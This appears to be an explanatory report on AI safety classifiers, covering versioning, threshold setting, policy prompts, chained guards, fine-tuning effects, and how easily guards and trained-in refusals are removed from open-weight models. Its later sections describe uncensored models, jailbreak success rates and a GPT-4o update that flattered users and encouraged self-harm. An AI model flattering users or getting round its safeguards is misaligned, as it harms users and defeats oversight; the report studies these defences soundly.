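| Classifier | Download source, revision identifier and a checksum of the weight files | "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", not the alias |
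| Policy | Full text of the category list in the prompt | The thirteen category definitions, saved on the day |
| Prompt format | The exact input, including start markers | The request, and whether it contained images |
| Threshold | Unsafe if the first word is "unsafe" with a probability above 0.5 | OpenAI's own verdict, or a stated cut-off for each category |
| Precision | 16-bit | Not available |
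| Serving software | vLLM 0.13.0, one comment at a time, temperature 0, prompt caching off | Not available |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA L40 graphics processor | Not available |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | 3 November 2026 |
| Results | Score and verdict for every comment, with any failures | The complete reply for every comment, with any errors |

The checksum is a short code computed from a file. It changes if even one bit of the file changes, so a later reader can use it to confirm that they have the same weights. For the hosted service, the date has to substitute for everything that OpenAI does not disclose.

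The last row matters most if something later goes wrong. A second team can use the verdict for each comment to see which ones changed and test whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. If the study reported only a total, a rerun that newly flagged ten comments and cleared ten others would look like a perfect reproduction. If the study had used a routing service, it would also need to record which host answered each request and whether the service retried any requests elsewhere.

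### Five technical requirements

Hartmann and colleagues turn Perspective's failures into a list of requirements for whatever replaces it. Five are technical, and five others concern governance.

| Requirement | What the tool or its users should do | The failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind every result, and fix a version that others can cite | Nobody could compare scores from different dates |
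| Validity | State what the tool measures, under which conditions, and where that stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores as a measure of hate speech or political incivility |
| Contextuality | Accept information about who is speaking, who the target is and what came before | Perspective scored each text in isolation |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree about the text | Scores assumed an equal mix of toxic and harmless text, which real traffic doesn't have |
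| Multilinguality | Test and report accuracy separately for each language | Accuracy was uneven across languages |

Reproducible results can still be invalid, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer every time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Keeping Perspective at one version would have made that result repeatable, but the tool would still have been unsuitable for this task.

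They conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements, and that OpenAI's endpoint meets neither. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits its loose definition of toxicity. Open guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users supply the definition in a policy prompt, but users track prompt versions no better than Jigsaw tracked its models.

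A position paper made this judgement without testing each classifier, and it seems too harsh on reproducibility. OpenAI offers a dated snapshot for now. Users of an open-weight classifier can already meet the requirement by pinning the weights and saving the prompt with them. This takes almost no effort, but it isn't yet common practice.

The validity requirement is much harder to meet, and policy prompts make it harder still because every new policy in effect creates a new measuring instrument, which someone has to check against examples labelled under that policy. Hartmann and colleagues advise that, until a better tool exists, researchers use human labels where they can and otherwise use open-weight classifiers with clear versions and calibrated scores.

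### Keeping a fixed classifier up to date

One objection is that language changes. People invent new slurs and coded phrases, partly to get past moderation, and a classifier from 2020 will miss them. On this view, Jigsaw was right to retrain Perspective, and a researcher who keeps using a frozen model gets repeatable results that become steadily less accurate.

Hartmann and colleagues agree that Perspective needed the updates but object that Jigsaw made them silently. A developer can release an update as a new numbered version, describe what changed, and keep the old version available. Hartmann and colleagues point to lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for testing language models, which gives every test a version number. Contributors have to raise the number whenever a change would make new results incomparable with old ones, and they log the date and the reason. The same routine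 would also work for a guard's weights or its policy prompt.

Having separate versions also lets users choose which one to run. The operator of a live comment section should switch to the new classifier soon after its release. A researcher tracking abuse over ten years needs one classifier for the whole period, and can run the new one on the same texts to see how much of an apparent trend comes from the choice of classifier.

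Providers retire old versions partly because they cost money to keep running, so comparing an old version with a new one works better with open weights, where anyone who has kept a copy can run it. When the two versions disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right, and only new human labels can settle that.

Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmarks that add new models over the years keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it with each addition. If the control scores have changed, the organisers should rescore every earlier model. If they no longer have a model's answers, they should mark its result as outdated or remove it.

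## What can a deployer change, and at what cost?

A deployer can change almost everything about an open guard, from the cut-off score to the model's parameters. Changing the cut-off takes a minute and is easy to undo. Retraining the parameters requires labelled examples, often thousands, and can damage the guard in ways that don't show up in its headline score. Customers of hosted services get only some of these options, within limits the provider sets.

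### Moving the threshold

A deployer can change the threshold without changing the model. *Shield Gemma*, Mozilla's documentation for running Google's guard, shows that the software compares the score with the threshold only after the model has finished. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes that comparison but not the scores, so a deployer who has saved last month's scores can work out what would have been flagged at any other threshold.

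The change can still have a large effect on users and moderators. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) break the rules. The table compares two thresholds on the same guard, using invented error rates, and the strict setting has the lower threshold.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Violations caught | 9,000 | 7,000 |
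| Violations missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 15% | 41% |

Moving from the loose setting to the strict one catches 2,000 more violations and flags 39,600 more harmless messages, or about 20 for each extra violation. The strict setting is worth it only if missing a violation is at least 20 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless message. That is probably true for self-harm on a children's service but not for swearing on a football forum. If only 0.1 per cent of messages broke the rules, the same change would wrongly flag about 200 harmless messages for each extra violation caught.

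Reviewing flags also takes staff time. If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes about 490 hours at the strict setting and about 140 at the loose one.

A deployer can set the threshold from its own harmless messages. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies a standard statistical method for this, conformal calibration, to classifiers built on language models. The deployer collects n fresh harmless messages and scores them all. For each new message with score s, the software then computes

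p = (1 + number of collected messages that scored s or higher) / (n + 1)

and flags the message if p is no higher than the target false positive rate. With 999 collected messages and a target of 1 per cent, the software flags a new message only if at most nine of the harmless ones scored as high. On average this keeps false positives at or below the target, provided that future harmless messages resemble the collected ones.

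In one test, the method in *ConformalGuard* cut the false positive rate of a classifier built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, but recall fell by 6.3 points. If meeting the target false positive rate lowers recall too much, the paper recommends rejecting the classifier.

A threshold set for one model may not suit another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide whether an AI assistant should offer help, a task that differs from moderation but uses the same kind of score. The threshold that gave a 2 per cent false-alarm rate varied more than threefold between models, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when run at another's threshold. A deployer who replaces or retrains a guard should therefore expect to set the threshold again.

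Some guards give a deployer little room to adjust the threshold. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict and found that 99.8 per cent of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When Na limited false positives to 1 per cent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard returns a score without writing anything, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 points on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested but had less reliable confidence scores. Plotting a few hundred scores before choosing a guard would show whether its threshold is useful.

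Checking an answer more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. Na's guard can re-read an answer after each sentence as the chatbot writes it. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95 per cent of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless ones. If a guard wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless text at each of 20 checks, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 18 per cent of harmless answers.

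### Changing the categories

A deployer can ignore a category after the guard has returned it, or remove it from the list the guard receives. Ignoring it leaves the guard's input and output unchanged. Removing it changes the input, so the guard may respond unexpectedly. For example, a site for crime writers might delete "violence" from Llama Guard's list and find that the guard now flags some murder scenes as criminal planning. To test for this, the deployer needs messages from the deleted category, which should now pass, and messages from the remaining categories, which the guard should still flag.

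Some guards have a middle category that the deployer can treat as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is one, and *TWGuard*, the study of guards for Taiwanese users, measured both settings. Treating "controversial" as unsafe improved F1 but tripled the false positive rate, to 3.9 per cent. The stricter setting flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war between Russia and Ukraine. A deployer could learn from reading those prompts, but not from the F1 score, that the stricter setting blocks ordinary political discussion.

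Adding a category is easy in newer guards. The hosting company Baseten's page for *PolicyLM-1B*, a small guard from the moderation company Musubi, describes two modes. One scores a fixed list of harms taken from NVIDIA's Aegis work, and the other lets the deployer enter category names and short rules. Accuracy on the fixed list doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new category, so each new category needs to be tested on its own labelled examples.

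### Writing a policy prompt

A policy prompt also leaves the model's parameters alone and changes only what it reads. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. The guide also advises writers to

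- state the exact output format near the top and repeat it just before the examples;
- avoid words such as "generally" and "usually";
- say which rule wins when two conflict;
- send ambiguous cases to a person.

Here is a short policy on those lines for a forum about crime novels.

```
# Spoilers in the crime novel forum

INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether a post gives away the plot of the novel in the thread title.
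Return exactly one character: 1, 0 or R.
1 = spoiler, 0 = no spoiler, R = send to a moderator.

A spoiler is a statement of fact about who committed the crime, who dies or how the novel ends. A warning is the word "spoiler" in the first line of the post.

VIOLATES (1)
The post contains a spoiler and has no warning.

A post is labeled SAFE (0) if it has a warning, if the writer is guessing and has not finished the novel, or if it gives an opinion of the ending without describing it. The warning rule overrides all the others.

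MODERATOR (R)
The post has no warning and its spoiler may be about a different novel.
If both 1 and R apply, return R.

Return exactly one character: 1, 0 or R.

EXAMPLES
"The gardener did it. I never saw that coming." -> 1
"RIP Inspector Hale. Chapter 30 broke me." -> 1
"I'm on chapter 3 and I bet the gardener did it." -> 0
"Spoiler! The gardener did it." -> 0
"The ending was a letdown." -> 0
"Just like her last one, where the sister dies." -> R
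```

Three of the examples make the same claim about the gardener and differ only in whether the writer is guessing or has given a warning, so they mark the boundary more clearly than three unrelated posts would. The definitions also avoid relying on facts missing from the classifier's input. A rule against revealing "events from the second half" would work only if the model had learned the book's plot.

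OpenAI's early testing suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it gives reasonable results with up to about 10,000. The spoiler policy is shorter, so it has room for more boundary cases. Each extra 100 tokens of policy adds $7 per million messages at the Bedrock price in the earlier cost example. Combining several policies in one request reduces the number of calls, but OpenAI found that each added policy causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

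A policy written for one guard may need changes for another. ROOST notes that CoPE-B-A4B, an open guard from the company Zentropi, accepts long policies without compression, and Ponak found that Shieldstral does better with detailed policies than with terse ones. ROOST also shares "policy packs", including OpenAI's on risks to teenagers and the Christchurch Call Foundation's on violent extremism, but warns users to check that a pack fits their setup. For example, OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers has the guard return "VALID" or "INVALID", which software expecting 0 or 1 could not parse.

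According to Ponak, a guard may score well on a public benchmark because its trained-in sense of harm happens to match the policy, then fail when a custom rule departs from it. The useful test cases are therefore the ones where the policy and ordinary ideas of harm disagree. On the crime forum, a guard that follows the policy should give 0 to a gruesome description of a murder that reveals nothing about the plot and 1 to a cheerful sentence naming the killer.

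Another good test is to edit one rule. If the deployer deletes the exception for posts with a warning, the verdicts on spoilers in those posts should change from 0 to 1 and all other verdicts should stay the same. OpenAI suggests running a revised policy on existing content before introducing it, which helps find definitions that are too broad.

### Chaining a small model with a larger one

A deployer can run a small, fast guard on every message and a larger, slower, more thorough one on a fraction of them. This takes a rule that decides which messages go on to the larger guard, and both models stay unchanged.

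In its own products, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to pick out relevant content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner, its internal reasoning classifier, then reviews what they find. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16 per cent of total computing in some OpenAI launches. In some cases, Safety Reasoner finishes its check in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

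Chaining a small guard with a larger one can help. In the earlier example, the strict setting flags 58,500 messages, of which 9,000 are violations. Suppose a larger guard checks only those messages, again with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate. It confirms 8,100 violations and wrongly flags 2,475 harmless messages, so precision rises from 15 to 77 per cent. Recall for the whole chain is 81 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the loose setting. At the earlier Bedrock prices, the larger guard would cost about $6.40, instead of $110 to check every message, plus the cost of the small guard.

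That calculation is optimistic because the two guards' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A harmless message that resembles a violation will often trigger both guards. If the larger guard wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless messages it received, precision would be 45 per cent. The larger guard also cannot recover the 1,000 violations that the small one missed, so the small guard's threshold should be low.

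A small guard can pass on the messages it is least sure about, instead of the ones it flags. When Na's guard handed over the least confident half of its cases, its error rate fell from 17.2 per cent on all cases to 5.5 per cent on those it kept. That implies an error rate of about 29 per cent on the half it handed over, so the larger guard needs to be good at hard cases. The method also depends on accurate confidence scores, because a message that the small guard gets wrong with 95 per cent confidence never reaches the larger one. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Qwen3Guard made substantially more errors with over 90 per cent confidence than the paper's own guard did.

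ROOST and Musubi published a guide to these decisions, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, in October 2026. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) outlines its approach. A deployer first compares models on accuracy on its own policy, cost at its own scale, speed, and how easily they follow changes to the policy. The second part of the guide covers chains of models, including which cases to send to a larger guard, where to set the cut-offs, and when a single guard works better.

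Ponak and colleagues give a live-chat example that combines PolicyLM-1.7B with two models from the games company Roblox, one that detects personal information and one called Sentinel. PolicyLM reads the deployer's policy and scores several categories in one pass. They say that generative guards, by contrast, take seconds per check and are too slow for live chat.

Chains aren't always the cheapest option. *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a 2026 conference paper on general language models, found that a small program that chose a model before running any beat the best chain on four of five datasets, mainly because a chain always incurs the cost of the cheap model first. That cost matters less for guards if the small guard costs very little to run, as in the example above. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of choosing a model for each input to safety guards.

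Deployers should test the chain as a whole, because testing each guard separately misses the errors they share. Reviewing only the messages that reach the larger guard also misses everything the small one let through. People can check for those misses by labelling a random sample of the messages that the small guard passed.

### Further training

Further training changes the guard's parameters or adds an adapter that alters its behaviour. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a deployer with a stable policy, plenty of traffic and people to label it may get better results from training than from a prompt.

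*TWGuard* suggests that far fewer examples can be enough when the starting model is already a guard. Its developers at Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecoms company, trained an adapter for Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 local prompts, keeping Llama Guard's prompt format. The table shows the results on 665 held-out prompts.

| Version | Training examples | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
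| Llama Guard 3, unchanged | none | 56% | 2.6% | 0.676 |
| Trained, half violations | 1,078 | 98% | 1.7% | 0.956 |
| Trained, 7% violations | 16,267 | 94% | 0.2% | 0.965 |

The unchanged guard often missed insults phrased as casual questions, a common style on Taiwanese forums. Training on the smaller dataset fixed most of these misses. Training on the larger one mainly reduced false alarms, perhaps because violations were about as rare in it as in real conversations.

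The lowest false positive rate, 0.2 per cent, is less certain than it looks because it represents one wrong flag among only 532 harmless prompts. The developers also drew most of their harmless examples from texts that other classifiers had scored as low in toxicity, which probably makes them easier to classify than a deployer's borderline cases. The trained guard doesn't seem to have lost its general ability, since it scored an F1 of 0.645 on ToxicChat, compared with a published 0.538 for the original.

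Computing was a small part of the cost, since training used only one graphics processor. But people had to check about 5,600 real and generated texts, with at least two people checking each real one.

Training can also remove a label that the deployer relies on. In *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, Jha describes an adapter for the smallest Qwen3Guard, trained on 11,272 examples derived from ExpGuard's data. Recall on ExpGuard's test set rose from 71.5 to 79.3 per cent, and the false positive rate barely changed. But the original guard had labelled 122 of the 2,275 items "controversial", and the adapted guard never used that label. A deployer's setting to allow controversial content would remain in its software but have no effect. Jha traces the loss to the training data, which had only two labels.

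### Did the training destroy the guard's judgement?

The most alarming result comes from *When Safety Geometry Collapses* by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), who trained adapters for three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the replies into refusals, harmful compliance and "ambiguous" replies that were neither.

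| Refusals out of 20 harmful prompts | Original | After training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters) | 17 (85%) | 0 (0%) | 15 (75%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 (5%) | 3 (15%) | 5 (25%) |
| WildGuard 7B | 7 (35%) | 1 (5%) | 4 (20%) |

The penalty in the last column is their proposed remedy. Before training, they find the 32 directions in the guard's internal representations that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. During training, they keep running a set of such prompts through both the original guard and the changing one, and they add a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

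total loss = task loss + λ × Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h − h₀)‖²

Here h is the representation of a prompt in the guard being trained, h₀ is the original guard's representation, U picks out the 32 directions, and F gives more weight to those with the strongest signals. The sum runs over several layers and is averaged over the prompts. The factor λ grows when the new task and the old safety behaviour pull the parameters in opposite directions. This lets the guard learn new things as long as it still separates harmful from harmless prompts roughly as before.

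Even with only 20 prompts, a fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance. The difference between 17 and 15 could be chance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the penalty restored the guard fully or only mostly.

The larger problem is that the researchers counted refusals, which chatbots write, while a guard's job is to return a label such as "unsafe". The unmodified Llama Guard "refused" one prompt in 20, and 18 of its replies counted as ambiguous, probably because a bare verdict is neither a refusal nor harmful help. Its refusals rose after training, so taken at face value, harmless training made Llama Guard safer, the opposite of what Hossain and colleagues conclude. They base their finding of partial damage on its internal representations, in which the distance between harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 12.3 to 10.0.

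The 20 prompts were also all harmful, so a guard that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent.

These results don't show whether the guards lost the ability to distinguish harmful from harmless text or only stopped producing their usual replies. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to answer questions like an assistant, so it may change a guard's replies without removing the distinction from its internal representations. WildGuard fits this explanation fairly well. Its refusals fell from seven to one, but a measure of how cleanly its representations separate harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01.

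Granite Guardian is different because its internal separation fell to zero, as did the similarity between its representations and the original's on two separate measures. A model that represented every prompt as the same list of zeros would produce these results. A numerical fault in that one run could break the model in this way as easily as a loss of safety knowledge could. Repeating the run with different random seeds would help distinguish these causes.

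A better test would use the probabilities that the guard assigns to its "safe" and "unsafe" labels, not the wording of its replies. It would compute AUPRC on several thousand labelled messages, including harmless ones, before and after training. If AUPRC held steady while the replies became unreadable, training would have damaged only the format, and the deployer could use the probabilities directly. If AUPRC fell to the share of violations in the test set, the guard would be no better than guessing.

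The study gives deployers good reason not to train a guard on ordinary chat examples. It provides much less evidence about training on labelled moderation examples in the guard's own format, which is how the Taiwanese developers improved theirs.

### Checks before using a changed guard

A new threshold needs only the second and last of these checks. A new policy, chain or adapter needs all of them.

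1. Keep the old guard, prompt and threshold together, so that the software can switch back to them.
2. Label at least 1,000 harmless messages and 200 violations from the product's own traffic. If the guard wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000, the true false positive rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. With 200 violations, a recall of 70 per cent is uncertain by about six points. Some of the violations should come from user complaints or random samples, because a set drawn only from the old guard's flags can't show what that guard missed.
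3. Compare the old and new verdicts message by message. Jha's adapter caught 117 violations that the original had missed and missed 19 that it had caught. Those 19 deserve reading, because they may all be of one kind.
4. Count how often each label appears, and how often the software can't read the reply. A label that has vanished, or a jump in unreadable replies, points to a format problem that recall alone would hide.
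5. Test the subjects and languages that the change wasn't supposed to affect.
6. Set the threshold again on harmless messages that played no part in training or in writing the policy.
7. Run the new guard alongside the old one on live traffic for a week or so without letting it block anything, and have people review a sample of the messages on which the two disagree.

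## How easily can a guard be removed?

The checks above are for a deployer who wants the guard to work. Someone who runs an open-weight model can instead leave the guard out. "Removing the safeguards" can mean leaving out the guard, loosening its rules, or training a chatbot to refuse less. These changes affect different components, and different people can make them.

### Who can remove what

The deployer can remove a guard without modifying it or the model it protects. The simplest way is to use software that never calls the guard or ignores its verdict.

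A loosened guard still runs, but it flags less because someone has raised its threshold, dropped a category or rewritten its policy prompt. This can be sensible, as on the crime writers' site that allows violence, but a company may also do it to get fewer complaints, without caring what gets through.

Changing a chatbot's trained-in refusals alters the main model and leaves the guard as it was.

| | Main model on a provider's servers | Main model downloaded |
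|---|---|---|
| Guard never called | The deployer can skip its own guard. The provider decides whether customers can switch off the built-in filters | Whoever runs the model |
| Policy or threshold loosened | The deployer, for its own guard; for the provider's filters, only within the provider's limits | Whoever runs the guard |
| Trained-in refusals changed | The provider, or a customer who uses the provider's fine-tuning service, if it has one | Anyone with the skill and hardware, or anyone who downloads a version that someone else has changed |

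The table omits a product's users because they can't do any of this. Someone typing into a shop's chatbot can't access the software that calls the guard, whether the shop hosts the model itself or rents it.

Hosted models aren't completely protected either, because customers can alter them through the fine-tuning services. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. But a provider can screen the training data, as OpenAI does for GPT-4o, and close the accounts of customers who abuse the service. It can't do either with people who have downloaded the weights.

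Customers of a company that hosts an open-weight model can't alter the hosted copy, but they can download and alter their own or look for a host that offers an altered one. Such hosts seem to be rare. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that in October 2025 only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter was "uncensored", the usual label for a model that someone has changed to refuse less.

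### Why publishing a guard doesn't protect the model

A guard's verdict has no effect until other software acts on it, so whoever runs that software decides whether the guard protects anyone. For a hosted model's built-in filters, the provider decides. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model with their own software, and the developer can't make that software call a guard. This is true even if the developer publishes a guard alongside the model, because the guard is a separate download that people can ignore.

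OpenAI acknowledges this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents its open-weight chat models. It warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to "replicate the system-level protections built into models served through our API and products". OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It also accepts that it can't add protections or revoke access after release. The same limit applies to its open guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, because developers decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts, as OpenAI said at its release.

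The Chinese company DeepSeek measured how much protection can be lost this way. Its hosted service has a risk control system that checks exchanges from outside the model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives results for its R1 model with and without that system:

| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, questions designed to get past refusals | Rejected, plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
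| Model alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% |
| Model with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets only the model, so DeepSeek advises developers who build services on open models to add controls comparable to its own. On plain questions, DeepSeek's controls raised rejections by 21.7 points but reduced unsafe answers by only 16.7, so they must also have blocked some safe answers. DeepSeek ran these tests on its own system, and another guard might do better or worse.

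Publishing weights also takes away the developer's ability to correct mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

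Casper and colleagues call external filters very valuable to release with open models, but omit them from their list of safeguards specific to such models because anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) largely agree in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, so its agreement makes this view somewhat more credible.

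In principle, a developer could lock a model so that it runs only after an authorised decryption step. This might also let the developer require a guard. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-scale model.

### How many altered models are there?

The most detailed count of publicly shared altered models comes from the AI security firm 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and reports 3,471 original models with deliberately reduced safeguards, from at least 1,055 accounts. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 more copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers.

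The number is growing quickly. People published about 89 new originals a month in the first 22 months of the period and about 338 a month after that. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, also reports rapid growth in models altered by one common method. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them, compared with about 600 in 2024.

These totals are rough. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results, and nobody checked the sorting against human judgements. 10a Labs counted pages on Hugging Face, so the same model can appear more than once, and it missed models that people share elsewhere or keep private. Sokhansanj earlier counted 8,608 pages, but the search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models whose refusals nobody had altered.

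The trend is more reliable than any single total because 10a Labs used the same method for every month. It may still overstate the growth somewhat, because 10a Labs dated each model by when it appeared, and its search missed older models that had already disappeared. Those missing models are unlikely to explain a near-fourfold jump in the monthly rate within weeks.

The counts also don't show how many people use these models or why. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend them, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. It could not tell whether the rest were legitimate. Some uses clearly are, such as the cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks mentioned in the NPR story.

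All of these figures concern trained-in refusals. Nobody can count the deployers who never call a guard, because leaving one out creates no public record, but download figures give weak evidence. OpenAI's download page for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard showed 5,595 downloads in a month, while Casper and colleagues' figure for the chat model gpt-oss-120b is more than 500 times as high. The two figures may come from different months, automated systems download the same model repeatedly, and deployers can choose a smaller or rival guard. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most people who run the chat model don't run OpenAI's guard with it.

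### What a separate guard makes possible

Because a guard is separate from the chatbot, it is easy to add as well as to leave out. A deployer can use Mistral's guard with Alibaba's chatbot, then later switch to a different chatbot and keep the same guard, policy and test set. The deployer should still recheck the guard's threshold, because the new chatbot's answers may differ in style or subject. Designs like LoRA-Guard are an exception, because their adapter fits only one chat model.

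The deployer can also test the guard without generating any chatbot answers. Testing trained-in refusals takes longer, because someone has to send the chatbot requests and judge whether each reply is a refusal, a harmless answer or real help with something dangerous.

Correcting a mistake is faster too. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules in its internal Safety Reasoner and adjusts them as it learns which risks occur in practice. If the rules were only in the main model's parameters, each adjustment would require more training and then tests of everything else the model does.

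A separate guard also keeps working when the main model becomes less safe. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its customer-service records and unknowingly weakens its refusals, the guard can still catch answers the chatbot would once have refused to give.

Some deployers may have good reason to combine a guard with a chatbot that refuses very little. A security company, for instance, needs a model that will discuss malware in detail, which a general-purpose chatbot may decline to do. The company could run a more permissive model and use a guard with a custom policy to block everything unrelated to its work. But if the guard failed, the product would have almost no protection.

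### What remains without a guard

Without a guard, four other kinds of protection may remain: refusals trained into the model, gaps in its knowledge, the rules of hosting platforms, and the law.

Trained-in refusals come with the weights and need no effort from the deployer. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 alone gave a safe answer or a rejection to about three quarters of the plain questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so refusals reduce harm from people who use a model unmodified. They protect much less against a determined person, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on published weights as "relatively easy to remove".

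Filtering material on a dangerous subject out of the training data is more durable, because the model never learns it and there is nothing to switch off. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dual-use biology, meaning research that could also help someone make a weapon. They used a keyword list to remove 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training. For the final stage, one version also used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

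That classifier does much the same job as a guard, but it runs before anyone downloads the model, so users can't undo its effects by leaving it out.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small updates to the parameters) on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks, and the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

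These results show that restoring the knowledge takes much more training after filtering. It may still be possible, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion on which the models originally trained. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the conversation or through a search tool.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a more recent paper, supports the main finding in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their other abilities, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper ranks strict filtering as the hardest to undo of the open-weight safeguards developed so far, but it describes the wider problem as unsolved.

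Filtering doesn't always work, however. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that details of the method matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't compare attempts.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A model needs no specialist knowledge to write an insult or a threat, so filtering is least effective against the harassment, hate and sexual content that most guards are built to catch. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

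Hosting platforms can take down altered models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. 10a Labs is more doubtful. The Hugging Face profile of one account that had published 936 repackaged copies was gone after 10a Labs finished collecting data, but 10a Labs says that copies remain available elsewhere. Both can be right, since a takedown stops someone who searches one website and gives up but not someone who keeps looking. Platforms could still have some effect by focusing on the busiest accounts, three of which produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies, though others might then take over the work.

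Developers' rules add little protection. Acceptable-use policies are often missing or non-binding, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. Legal duties can influence a registered company with something to lose, but they are hard to enforce against an anonymous individual.

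### Which harms a removable guard addresses

A removable guard still works on people who don't control the software that calls it, which includes almost everyone who uses a product. A teenager who asks a homework app for ways to hurt a classmate can't remove the app's guard, even if the company behind the app downloaded both the guard and the main model. An adult who signs up for a service to misuse it can't remove its guard either.

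A guard also helps with accidents, where nobody wants the harmful result. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, neither the customer nor the pharmacy had a reason to remove the guard. The guard can still fail in such cases because of limited accuracy or coverage.

Careless deployment is a harder case. Tse and colleagues say add-on guards prevent accidental misuse and give developers a starting point for their own safety systems. A free guard makes it cheaper for a small team to protect its users, but a careless team may never install one. Guards would probably help more of these teams if the software for running open models switched one on by default, so that teams had to choose to turn it off.

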